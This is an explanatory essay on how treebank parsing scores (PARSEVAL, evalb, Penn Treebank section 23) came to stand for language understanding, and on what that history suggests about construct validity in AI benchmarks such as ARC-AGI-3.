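# What treebank parsing teaches about benchmarks that measure component skills

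## How parsing scores came to stand for language understanding

Parsing a sentence means working out its grammatical structure, that is, which words form a group and what each group modifies. A parser is a program that does this. From the early 1990s until about 2018, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, compared parsers mainly by how closely their output matched trees that annotators had drawn by hand. They often took a higher score as progress towards machines that understand text. Many AI benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 also score one skill, and people cite the results as evidence about something larger, such as general ability or safety. Parsing is a good case to learn from because its outcome is already known.

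Take the sentence "The inspector photographed the driver with the cracked phone." Either the inspector took the picture with a cracked phone, or the driver was holding one. The words and their order are the same in both readings. Only the grouping differs, and brackets can show it:

- Inspector's phone: (The inspector) (photographed (the driver) (with the cracked phone))
- Driver's phone: (The inspector) (photographed (the driver (with the cracked phone)))

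Each bracketing is a parse. Linguists usually draw it as an upside-down tree, with the whole sentence at the top and the words as leaves. A program would seem to need to know how the words are grouped before it can answer "What did the inspector take the picture with?", and this is more or less the whole argument that understanding requires parsing.

System builders turned the argument into a design called the pipeline. One program splits the text into words and tags each word with its part of speech. A parser then builds the tree. A third program uses the tree to identify who did what to whom, which linguists call predicate-argument structure, and a fourth works out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. The last program uses all of this to answer a question, translate the sentence or fill in a database record. Each stage works only on the output of earlier stages, so if the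 parser attaches the phone to the driver instead of the inspector, later stages are unlikely to correct the mistake.

Michael Collins measured a loss of this kind in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies* (1996). He placed a separate tagger, which was right on about 97% of words, in front of his parser. When he passed the parser the tagger's probabilities for the possible tags instead of its single best guess, parsing accuracy rose by about half a percentage point.

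In a pipeline, parsing is a component skill, an ability that people take to be part of a larger one, called the target. Here the target is language understanding, or some practical result that depends on it, such as correct answers to questions about a text. A proxy benchmark is a test of something other than the target whose score people cite as evidence about the target. A parsing test used only to choose between two parsers is an ordinary test of parsing, but it becomes a proxy benchmark when somebody takes the higher score as evidence of better understanding.

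There are two ways to evaluate a component such as a parser. Intrinsic evaluation scores the component's output against an answer key. For a parser, a scoring program compares its brackets for a sentence with an annotator's. Extrinsic evaluation scores a larger system that uses the component. For example, an engineer might run the same question-answering system with two different parsers and count the right answers from each. Intrinsic evaluation takes few resources, is quick to repeat, and is possible before any larger system exists, but it relies on the assumption that better brackets will lead to better answers.

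### Comparing grammars that agreed on almost nothing

Around 1990 even intrinsic evaluation was difficult, because there was no agreed answer key. Companies and universities had each written large grammars of English, and these grammars bracketed the same sentences differently. *A Procedure for Quantitatively Comparing the Syntactic Coverage of English Grammars* (Black, Abney and colleagues, 1991) compared nine of them, from IBM, AT&T, Boeing, New York University and elsewhere. The people behind these grammars were among the paper's fifteen authors, and each wrote down the one parse they would ideally want for three sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. For "The famed Yankee Clipper, now retired, has been assisting as a batting coach", all nine shared just two brackets, "as a batting coach" and, inside that, "a batting coach". Over the three sentences they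 shared six.

Many of these differences seem to be more about notation than about English. Grammars differed over whether to treat a comma as a separate word, and whether to nest the auxiliaries in "has been assisting" one inside another or leave them in a flat row. They also differed over whether the "to" of an infinitive belongs with the verb alone or with the whole verb phrase, and in their use of invisible elements to mark a missing word.

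Black and colleagues therefore proposed to strip out the places where conventions clashed and to compare what was left. Their procedure, which later researchers call PARSEVAL, has three steps:

1. Erase auxiliaries, "not", the infinitival "to", invisible elements, possessive endings and punctuation. "Miss Xydis was best when she did not need to be too probing" shrinks to "Miss Xydis was best when she need be too probing".
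2. Delete every pair of brackets that now encloses a single word, a single group or nothing.
3. Compare the remaining brackets with those of a hand-made parse of the same sentence, reduced in the same way.

The names of the groups, such as "noun phrase", do not count, so researchers could compare grammars that used different names on the same sentences.

To see whether this was enough, the group tried the procedure on 14 Brown Corpus sentences, again with each expert's ideal parse. The standard was a "majority parse" that a program computed from the experts' own parses. On average, the ideal parses contained 94% of the majority parse's brackets. This was a large improvement on the near-total disagreement over the three sentences, and it persuaded the group that a common standard was possible. The figure is generous, though. The sample was tiny, the erasures had already removed many known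 disagreements, and the standard was derived from the same parses it was used to judge. The trial also did not test the standard that the group went on to recommend, the University of Pennsylvania's parse. The group was comfortable with that choice at the current level of fit, and a crucial reason was that people produced the Pennsylvania parses by hand.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do on paper, and the 1991 authors give an example: the phrase "The prospect of cutting back spending". The standard parse is ((The prospect) (of (cutting back spending))). The candidate, the parse under test, is (The (prospect (of ((cutting back) spending)))). Leaving out single words, the two contain these groups:

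| Group of words | Standard | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The prospect of cutting back spending | yes | yes |
| The prospect | yes | no |
| prospect of cutting back spending | no | yes |
| of cutting back spending | yes | yes |
| cutting back spending | yes | yes |
| cutting back | no | yes |
| Total | 4 | 5 |

The two parses share three brackets. Recall is the share of the standard's brackets that the candidate also has, 3/4. Precision is the share of the candidate's brackets that the standard also has, 3/5. Black and colleagues left these as two numbers. Later papers usually merge them into bracket F1, their harmonic mean:

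F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a parser gains little from raising recall by proposing brackets everywhere, or from raising precision by proposing only the safest ones.

The procedure also counts crossing brackets, groups that overlap with a group in the standard without either containing the other. The candidate's only crossing bracket is "prospect of cutting back spending", which crosses the standard's "The prospect" because they share a word but each contains a word that the other lacks. The candidate's "cutting back" is also missing from the standard, but it fits inside "cutting back spending" and crosses nothing. Every bracket counts equally in these totals, no matter how much getting it wrong would affect a reader's understanding.

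### The answer key from Pennsylvania

A treebank is a collection of sentences whose grammatical structure people have marked by hand, and the Penn Treebank is the best known for English. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes its first phase, from 1989 to 1992, when the project tagged nearly 4.9 million words for part of speech and bracketed the grammatical structure of about 2.9 million of them. The bracketed text included roughly a million words each of Dow Jones news stories and the Brown Corpus, plus scientific abstracts, computer manuals, passages by American authors, and government bulletins.

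Donald Hindle's parser, Fidditch, produced a rough analysis, which the annotators corrected with a mouse. Fidditch was designed to leave a phrase unattached when it could not determine where the phrase belonged, so the annotators' main job was to join the pieces. The unattached phrases were largely of the kind that makes the inspector's sentence ambiguous. According to Marcus and colleagues, Fidditch left them unattached because choosing the right attachment almost always takes information from outside grammar. An annotator works out from the surrounding text who had the phone, then draws the bracket.

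A person needs some understanding of a sentence to parse it, which complicates the picture of the parse as raw material for understanding. It also adds a second reason to treat parsing scores as a measure of language understanding. The first reason, from the pipeline view, is that later programs need good parses. The second is that a program that attaches phrases correctly has presumably picked up something about what the sentences mean. These reasons are easy to confuse, but either can be wrong without the other being wrong.

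Speed shaped the treebank as much as linguistics did. Annotators correcting Fidditch's full output managed about 475 words an hour after six weeks. With a simplified, "skeletal" analysis, which didn't require them to separate the phrases a verb needs from optional modifiers, they reached between 750 and well over 1,000 words an hour after a few months, though the rate varied a good deal from person to person. The project chose the skeletal version. Early trials had also shown that annotators could not always make this distinction, and that their decisions were inconsistent when they were forced to. When annotators were unsure where a phrase attached, they could mark it as ambiguous. Marcus and colleagues show such a case in a news story about a boatload of warriors blown ashore 375 years ago, where "blown ashore" can modify either "boatload" or "warriors", giving two trees with the same meaning.

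The 1993 account does not present the treebank as a test of understanding. The project's stated uses included building statistical models of grammar, developing linguistic theory, studying intonation and comparing parsing models. Its authors did expect work on large bodies of real text to bring rapid progress in "text understanding". They also reported that many users were asking for annotation of predicate-argument structure, including the logical subject and object of each verb, which is closer to meaning than the brackets the treebank already had.

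### Twenty-three years on section 23

Researchers soon settled on the *Wall Street Journal* part of the treebank, which comes in 25 numbered sections. They trained parsers on sections 2 to 21, about 40,000 sentences, and tested them on the 2,416 sentences of section 23. *Measuring efficiency in high-accuracy, broad-coverage statistical parsing* (2000) treats this split as standard in the field.

PARSEVAL's designers had wanted to compare grammars that people wrote by hand. *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* (Magerman, 1995) presented SPATTER, a parser with no hand-written grammar, which learned its decisions from annotated sentences. IBM had spent ten years on a grammar for its own computer manuals, and on 1,473 test sentences that grammar produced a parse without crossing brackets 69% of the time. SPATTER, trained on 30,800 annotated sentences from the same domain, did so 76%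 of the time. Since SPATTER also used the Penn Treebank's names for groups, Magerman could score the names as well as the boundaries, and such "labelled" scores became the usual ones. They are a little stricter. On the news text he tested, precision was 86.3% without labels and 84.5% with them. Researchers were now using a measure meant for grammars with conflicting conventions to score how well programs had learned the conventions of one treebank.

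How does such a parser choose between two trees? In Collins's parser of 1996 the rule is

T_best = argmax_T P(T | S)

which means that, among all candidate trees T for a sentence S, the parser returns the one with the highest estimated probability. The estimate comes largely from counts of word pairs. For any two words, the model divides the number of training sentences' word pairs in which one modified the other by the number of times the two turned up in the same sentence, and it falls back on parts of speech when a pair is too rare to count. It also takes account of the distance between the words and any verbs or commas in between. For the inspector's sentence the model would weigh "with" as a modifier of "photographed" against "with" as a modifier of "driver". The phone has no influence on that choice, because the model treats each link between words as independent of the rest. A reader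 would probably start from the phone, since one can take a picture with a phone.

This is crude, but it worked. When Collins removed the information about particular words and left only parts of speech, recall fell from 85.0% to 76.1%. So the parser had learned a good deal about which English words go together, and that knowledge helped it make many correct attachments. Annotators draw on much more knowledge than this, and we can't tell from a score of 85 alone which kind of knowledge produced it.

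The scores then rose for more than two decades. All of the following are labelled scores on *Wall Street Journal* test sentences:

| Parser | Year | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magerman (SPATTER) | 1995 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 84.1 |
| Collins | 1996 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Collins, generative model | 1997 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| Charniak | 2000 | – | – | 89.5 |
| Kitaev and Klein, treebank only | 2018 | 93.20 | 93.90 | 93.55 |
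| Kitaev and Klein, with pretrained word vectors | 2018 | 94.85 | 95.40 | 95.13 |

The SPATTER row comes from Collins's 1996 test, because Magerman's paper reports results on section 00. The F1 values for the 1990s are calculated from the published recall and precision. The 1997 row comes from Collins's *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*. The 2000 row comes from Charniak's *A Maximum-Entropy-Inspired Parser*, which gives a plain average of precision and recall. At these values, the average is nearly the same as the harmonic mean.

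The two rows for 2018 come from *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018). Its parser is a neural network built on self-attention, which lets the network combine information from any two positions in a sentence and also underlies today's large language models. The parser scored 93.55 when trained on the treebank alone and 95.13 when ELMo was added. ELMo is a separate network that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and other researchers had trained it on ordinary text without any trees. Systems that combined several models or used outside data had reached 94.66 the year before. From SPATTER to the last row, the gap to a perfect score shrank from about 16 points to about 5, a reduction of roughly 70%.

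Early in that climb, Magerman compared SPATTER's output with the treebank "in the absence of an NL system", meaning a complete natural-language system that would use the parser. He wrote that it remained to be shown that an accurate parser of broad coverage could improve a text-processing application. He also observed that text processing in general was moving away from parsing. Having just built a better parser, he took this as a sign that existing parsers were inadequate. But people would also abandon parsers if their applications could do without them. Scores on Section 23 could not help decide between these explanations, because a parser would get the same score under either.

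### Components and whole systems at the Message Understanding Conferences

Another group of researchers was scoring whole systems at the time. The Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy laboratory ran with support from the defence research agency DARPA, were in effect contests in information extraction. Teams received sample texts and a description of a type of event, built a system, and ran it without further changes on unseen texts. For each event, the system filled in a template with slots such as the time, the place and the people involved. The organisers scored the slots for recall and precision against an answer key prepared by hand. The template grew from 10 slots in 1989 to 47 in the joint-venture task of 1993, where the best overall result was 57% recall and 64% precision.

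Grishman and Sundheim (1996), in *Message Understanding Conference*, describe why the organisers then grew uneasy with testing only systems' final output. Most teams had spent six months on the 1993 tasks, much of that work was useless for any other task, and nobody could tell whether the underlying technology was improving. Systems were also relying increasingly on shallow methods, mostly matching local word patterns. In December 1993 a planning committee decided to add three tests of internal processing to the sixth conference. These covered coreference (linking expressions that refer to the same person, such as "Mr. James" and "he"), word sense disambiguation (choosing between the senses of a word), and predicate-argument structure, which systems were supposed to derive from a parser's output.

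The committee openly acknowledged that testing a component presumes a system should have it. The technology might develop quite differently, in which case the tests could turn out to be "irrelevant distractions", so teams could skip them and still enter the main extraction task. The experiment seemed worthwhile because most of the committee considered the components fairly basic aspects of understanding.

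In June 1994, before the contest, the organisers dropped the tests of predicate-argument structure and word senses and kept only coreference. When volunteers tried to annotate trial texts, nearly every construction beyond simple clauses and noun phrases had raised new questions about predicate-argument structure, and the distinctions between word senses were often too fine to apply consistently. The problems with annotating coreference seemed the easiest to solve. The organisers were also convinced that extraction depended on coreference, whereas most extraction systems did not build full predicate-argument structures.

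The pipeline was a real and influential design, but in 1995 most entrants in the best-known contest for complete systems used a cascade of simple pattern recognisers. Early patterns picked out names and organisations, and later ones picked out the events of interest. The results also show that systems can do far better on a component than on the whole task. In a separate task that asked only for names, dates, amounts of money and the like, the top system reached 96% recall and 97% precision. In the full task, which concerned changes of company executives, the highest overall performance was 47% recall and 70% precision. Grishman and Sundheim could not say what was holding the systems back, but they suspected a mixture of limited patterns, missing background knowledge and failures of coreference.

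### Understanding tasks without a parser

Parsing remained a central research problem for two more decades, and scores on section 23 kept rising. Pretrained language models eventually displaced the parser from the design of language systems. These models are neural networks that first learn from large amounts of unannotated text, typically by predicting words from their context. Developers then adapt them to a particular task with a smaller set of examples.

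ELMo was an early success of this kind. Kitaev and Klein note that its creators had achieved the best results across a range of language tasks by adding ELMo's word representations to existing models. ELMo takes in the characters of each word and the context around it, without a parse tree. BERT, a pretrained model that Google researchers released in October 2018, took the approach further. Developers could adapt the same network to many understanding tasks with few added components, and it led the standard tests of the time using plain text as input, without a parser.

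Pretraining raised the score of Kitaev and Klein's parser by about a point and a half. It also made a separate parser optional for many of the tasks that parsers had been built to support. A developer who wanted to know whose phone was cracked could train a model directly on questions and answers. Such a model may still compute something like a parse on the way to its answer, but finding out requires experiments on the models themselves.

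## Writing down what a component score is meant to show

Scores on section 23 went on rising after the builders of language systems had stopped needing parsers. The scores could still be good evidence for some claims and useless for others, so an evaluator should start by writing the claim down. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the point as a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

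M(F) is the set of scores that a group of models F got on the benchmark, I is the inference somebody wants to draw from them, and A is everything else that must be true for the inference to be valid. They recommend stating the inference, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against each condition, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

The most modest inference from a score is that the model would do about as well on more items of the same kind. This requires enough test data, drawn independently from a single source, that the developers did not use to build the model. A parser's score on section 23 is a fairly good estimate of how it would do on more *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the same years, although researchers chose methods by their scores on that section for two decades, so it has had some influence on how parsers are built.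 Nearly all the other conclusions that people want to draw from a score require more assumptions.

### Four uses of one number

| Use | Example from parsing | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Parser A is better than parser B | Both ran under the same conditions, the gap is too big to be chance, and the answer key does not favour one design |
| Tracking progress | Parsers improved between 1995 and 2018 | The test and the scoring stayed the same. For progress on the target, gains on the component must carry over to it |
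| Showing that an ability is present | This parser can tell what a phrase modifies | No shortcut leads to a high score. For the target, having the component must be enough |
| Showing that an ability is absent | This parser cannot do so | The test let the system do its best. For the target, there must be no way to reach it without the component |

The last two uses rest on different assumptions about how parsing relates to understanding. If we conclude from a high parsing score that a system understands text, we assume that parsing is sufficient for understanding, whereas if we conclude from a low score that it does not, we assume that parsing is necessary. The pipeline argument was that parsing is necessary, because a program must know how the words group before it can answer the question. Even if that were right, it would only justify concluding that a system with a low score does not understand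 text, but people mostly cited the rising scores as evidence that systems did.

A middle position is that parsing errors were holding applications back, so fewer errors would mean better applications. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it has to be tested on applications, and Magerman pointed out in 1995 that nobody had yet shown it to be true. The absence claim also did badly. BERT led the understanding tests of 2018 even though it outputs no tree and so, unmodified, could not be scored on section 23.

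Two cases from other fields show how much a conclusion drawn from a score depends on the assumptions behind it. ImageNet is a benchmark in which programs sort photographs into fixed classes, and researchers treat gains on it as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka split this into two further inferences, one from ImageNet to other sets of images, and one from all those sets to the general idea of image classification. Their second case is about inferring an absence from poor scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge, all the models predicted young people's life outcomes badly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Before concluding that, they would have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as too few families in the data or the lack of an important variable.

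### How the parsing claim grew

In 1991 Black and colleagues wanted to compare the syntactic coverage of grammars. Over the next two decades the same basic calculation came to support a series of larger claims:

1. Grammar A agrees with the Pennsylvania brackets more often than grammar B does.
2. Parser A reproduces the Pennsylvania analysis of news text better than parser B does.
3. Parser A is better at finding the grammatical structure of English.
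4. A language system would work better with parser A in it.
5. Machines are getting better at understanding language.

The score nearly establishes the first two on its own. Inferring the third from it means assuming that the treebank's conventions are the right description of English. Gaizauskas, Hepple and Huyck (1998), in *A Scheme for Comparative Evaluation of Diverse Parsing Systems*, objected that a parser whose style of analysis differs from the treebank's is penalized however good it is. They called the pairing of PARSEVAL and the Penn Treebank the "dominant paradigm", and noted that it encouraged researchers to tune parsers to the grammar implicit in one collection.

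On the fourth claim, they acknowledged that users have no direct interest in parse trees, and that a parser's effect on a finished product is too hard to measure in a way that helps the parser's developers. They argued that researchers should therefore score parser output directly, as long as someone shows separately that parsing improves applications. Their evidence was that most entrants in the Message Understanding Conferences did at least some partial parsing, and that many would do more if it were more reliable. This shows that system builders wanted parsers, but not that a one-point gain in bracket F1 improved their systems.

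The name of the measure hid some of the change. In 2006, Dan Zeman noted on the wiki of ÚFAL, a computational linguistics institute in Prague, that the standard way of scoring parsers no longer matched the 1991 paper, though people still tended to call it PARSEVAL.

### What the scoring program leaves out

Once the claim is on paper, an evaluator can compare it with what the test covers. The 1991 procedure erased several kinds of word before scoring, including "not". Take these two sentences:

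- The inspector did photograph the driver.
- The inspector did not photograph the driver.

After the erasures, both read "The inspector photograph the driver". Making these erasures was sensible for comparing grammars with clashing conventions, but it would be strange when measuring understanding.

The later standard scoring program, evalb, by Satoshi Sekine and Michael Collins, kept only some of the erasures. Zeman's notes at ÚFAL compare the 1991 paper with evalb under the settings that match Collins's work:

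| Material | 1991 procedure | evalb |
|---|---|---|
| "not", auxiliaries, infinitival "to", possessive endings | erases | keeps |
| Invisible elements that mark a missing word | erases | erases |
| Punctuation | erases all of it outside words | erases the commonest marks |
| Names of groups, such as "noun phrase" | ignores | scores |
| Function tags, such as "subject" | ignores | erases |

The rule of ignoring punctuation, for example, stayed in use after the reason for it had gone. The doctoral thesis *Exploiting Diversity for Natural Language Parsing* says the statistical parsing community ignored punctuation for "purely historical reasons", because some of the earliest parsers had left each comma attached to the neighbouring word.

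Restoring "not" helped less than one might hope, because the word usually sits inside a verb phrase without a bracket of its own, and evalb counts it as just one more word when it locates the start and end of each group. The loss of function tags matters more. *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English* (2021) explains that a group marked as a subject in the key still matches if the parser has marked it as an object, and for that reason it scores these tags separately.

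A second pair shows what evalb's remaining erasures cost:

- The inspector promised the driver to leave.
- The inspector persuaded the driver to leave.

In the first sentence the inspector is going to leave, and in the second the driver is. Annotators marked this difference in the treebank's second release by putting an invisible subject before "to leave", with an index that points to the right person. The scoring program deletes the invisible subject, so the two answer keys end up with the same brackets and names. A parser can therefore get full marks on both sentences without any representation of who leaves.

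### The objections of 1998, and the defence

In *Parser Evaluation* (1998), Carroll, Briscoe and Sanfilippo surveyed the ways researchers scored parsers and found none entirely satisfactory. They objected, among other things, that bracket scoring can penalise mistakes out of proportion to their seriousness. One wrong attachment deep inside a sentence can produce a crossing bracket at every level above it, even if the phrase is a harmless aside between dashes. Confusing a phrase that the verb needs with an optional modifier may not lower the score at all. Precision also penalises a parser for correct structure that the treebank omits, so the developers of a more detailed parser have to "dumb down" its output before scoring it.

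They pass on an observation by Carpenter and Manning that applies to the inspector and the cracked phone. The treebank's style of bracketing puts "the driver" in its own group inside "the driver with the cracked phone". If the driver had the phone and the parser assigns it to the inspector, no brackets cross. Precision and recall count the mistake as only one missing bracket out of seven, for an F1 of about 92%. A very good parser of the 2000s scored at that level, yet this parser has got the only interesting thing about the sentence wrong.

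Carroll and colleagues thought the main weakness of all existing evaluation methods was that none related parses to the tasks people might use them for. They asked how important the remaining 20% of a tree is to the interpretation when 80% is correct. How accurate a parse needs to be depends on the task. A program that turns sentences into logical formulas probably needs the whole tree right, while one that collects statistics about the main words of phrases can tolerate misplaced modifiers.

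Their alternative kept precision and recall but applied them to grammatical relations between words. Annotators would write down these relations, and a scoring program would compare lists of them. For "John tried to open the window", the list would include John as the subject of both "tried" and "open". The scheme would also separate the promise from the persuasion, because the subject of "leave" is the inspector in one list and the driver in the other.

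Bracket scoring had advantages that help explain why it lasted. Carroll and colleagues concede that it needed relatively undetailed annotation, coped fairly well with annotation errors, and allowed some comparison between systems of different design. Gaizauskas and colleagues, who disliked the measure, warned that research tends to become unfocused and repetitive without a yardstick. Twenty years later, *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) made the strongest case for it. The paper is about machine translation, where researchers were comparing scores that different programs had computed in different ways, and it holds up parsing as the example to follow. Bracket scoring has many hidden choices, such as whether to count the topmost group or the punctuation, but evalb came with a settings file that fixed each of them, which made almost thirty years of results comparable.

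Even evalb's score depends slightly on part-of-speech tagging. Evalb recognises punctuation by its tag, so if a parser mistags a quotation mark, the sentence can end up the wrong length, and evalb then drops it from the score. Still, the defence seems right that evalb should be judged by how well it ranks parsers on a shared text. The objections apply to the fourth claim in the list above, which needs the score to be informative about applications, so one can accept both the defence and the objections.

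### Construct validity, and how often benchmark authors check it

Psychologists met this problem long ago, because nobody can look at a person's intelligence or personality directly and compare it with the test result. Their term for the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures is construct validity, the "construct" being the ability or trait in question. It has several parts:

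- Content validity: the test covers all the important aspects of the construct. A test of understanding that cannot register who leaves is short on this.
- Convergent validity: scores agree with other tests of the same construct. One could check whether parsers rank the same way on brackets and on grammatical relations.
- Discriminant validity: scores do not simply follow some different ability. Collins's parser lost about nine points of recall without its information about particular words, so familiarity with the newspaper's vocabulary is an obvious suspect.
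- Criterion validity: scores agree with an outside standard, usually the outcome people care about. For a parser this might be the number of questions that a larger system answers correctly.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how language-model benchmarks define and measure the phenomena they are about. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each article, a reviewer recorded the phenomenon the benchmark was about, the task, the scoring metric and the claims made in the article. For section 23, the phenomenon would be syntactic analysis, the task bracketing news sentences and the metric F1. "Language understanding" would appear only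 if someone entered it as the phenomenon.

Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Most of the phenomena (61.2%) were composites of several abilities. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which is a problem even when benchmarks are only used for ranking. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, but this category was fairly loose and included suggestions that a benchmark's design better captured what users want. A comparison with a more realistic setting appeared in 31.2%, and this was the closest item on the list to a check against the target.

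The figures that rest on reviewers' judgement need some caution. In a sample of 46 articles, each read by two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two experts could easily differ on what counts as "contested", whereas the presence of a statistical test is easier to verify. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

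Bean and colleagues recommend that authors define the phenomenon precisely, break a composite into its parts, and measure each part separately. This is good advice for finding out what a model can do, but it produces more component scores, and somebody still has to show how the parts combine into the composite.

### Does the claim need a theory?

Researchers disagree about how much an evaluator has to say about the construct itself. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues for nomological networks, an idea Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. A nomological network is a web of stated relations between abilities and observable results, and a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the web. Freiesleben takes an example from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts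 narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers should draw the network before writing the test. They can then check whether scores correlate as the network predicts, and they are less likely to leave part of the ability out of the test.

The rival account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, requires only that the evidence justify a particular interpretation and use of the score. This approach underlies the formula at the start of this section. Freiesleben considers it insufficient for claims about reasoning or morality, because one can argue at length about what follows from a score without saying what the score measures. He also rejects a third account, Denny Borsboom's, which requires that the construct exist and cause the test results. Researchers who study the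 internals of language models have so far identified mechanisms mostly for narrow behaviours such as addition.

Borsboom objects that hardly any psychological term can be defined by such a network. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggled because they could not give the same people dozens of tests, whereas running one more benchmark on a language model is easy. He admits that a network from human psychology may not fit language models, but he would still start from one because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend.

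The history of parsing is a reason to be wary of that last step. In people, bracketing a sentence correctly goes together with understanding it, and annotators needed that understanding to do the bracketing. The link was much weaker in the parsers of the 1990s, because counts of word pairs were enough to get many attachments right. A network based on how these skills relate in people would have predicted that a parser with a high bracket score also understood the sentences.

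The two camps disagree less in practice than one would expect from their labels. Kane accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a supporting network of theory, and Freiesleben co-wrote the paper that uses Kane's approach. How much theory is needed depends mainly on how broad the claim is. The claim that parser A beats parser B on news text needs almost none, while the claim that better parsing means better understanding is itself a theory, with links that people could have tested.

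### One model, two scores, one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, names these as four components of what it calls agentic intelligence. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the launch in March 2026 that the score depends on efficiency. For each level, the human action count is divided by the model's and the result is squared, up to a maximum score of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the human reference is 10 gets 1% for the level. At launch, every leading model scored below 1% overall.

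On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the new model on the semi-private set of games. Each score used a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them.

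The two headline figures also used different reasoning settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. With both set to "max", the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model had saturated the benchmark, citing the 99.9% score. A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so near the top that it no longer separates them. This fairly describes the adapter results, but scores on the Standard harness could still rise by 37 points.

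Written out in full, the two figures support these claims:

- 62.7%: through the same minimal interface that other companies' models get, Astra at its highest reasoning setting earned 62.7% of the available efficiency score on these games. This is a figure for ranking, and for progress between models on that interface.
- 99.9%: with memory features that its developer designed, Astra can learn games of this kind and finish practically all of them about as efficiently as the human reference. This is a claim that an ability is present.

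The most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overstated the improvement because the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison without mentioning this. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for models released within a few months of each other.

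The 7.8% had already proved a weak basis for an absence claim. In July the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called it "terribly low" beside human players on a test of a kind of intelligence that AI struggles with, though he noted that it was far above any earlier model's score. Later that month OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when staff turned on retained reasoning and the condensing of long histories. The original harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. A good part of the low score was therefore a failure of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Some of the shortfall was real, since OpenAI put the average human tester at 48% on the same games.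 Poor elicitation could also make an absence claim about a dangerous ability wrong.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in the harness that gives its models higher scores, and there is a serious argument for the plain one. The Decoder reported that, at the launch, an older model scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness built by hand for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In that case the engineers had solved the puzzle. This objection applies less to the adapter, because its memory features are general and ARC Prize reported the results itself. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score with labels, reasoning that one compares models under equal conditions and the other shows what a model does with its provider's tools.

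Neither figure supports the claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Inferring AGI from these games requires assuming that they represent all other skills, but ARC Prize itself says that the games have deterministic rules, closed goals and a narrow scope. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) disputed a claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the model is AGI, calling the result impressive but saying that the key unknown is how robust the ability is. ARC Prize had stated at the launch, when no model could reach 1%, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

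## Checking whether systems still depend on the component skill

A parsing score is informative about language understanding only while parsing is still connected to how systems understand text. A parser's mistakes may cause errors in later programs in the pipeline, or a single underlying ability may produce both good parses and good answers. In the second case, the score can be informative even if the system never builds a parse tree while answering.

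Either link can break when engineers change how they build systems, and the benchmark will go on producing scores as before. An evaluator can check with three tests:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Sign that the target depends on the component | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Takes the component away or scrambles it, then reruns the target task | The target score falls | The task may be too easy to need the component |
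| Add more | Strengthens the component and leaves the rest alone | The target score rises by more than other extra training would raise it | The system may already have enough of the component |
| Dissociate | Looks for systems that have the component without the target, or the target without the component | None turn up | Poor elicitation can make a skill look absent |

### Scrambling the syntax

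In a pipeline, an engineer can run the "remove" test by disconnecting the parser and counting how many answers go wrong. A pretrained model such as BERT has no parser to disconnect, so researchers have damaged the input sentences instead. For example, shuffling the words in "The inspector photographed the driver" makes it impossible to tell who photographed whom. A model that needs this information should then give worse answers.

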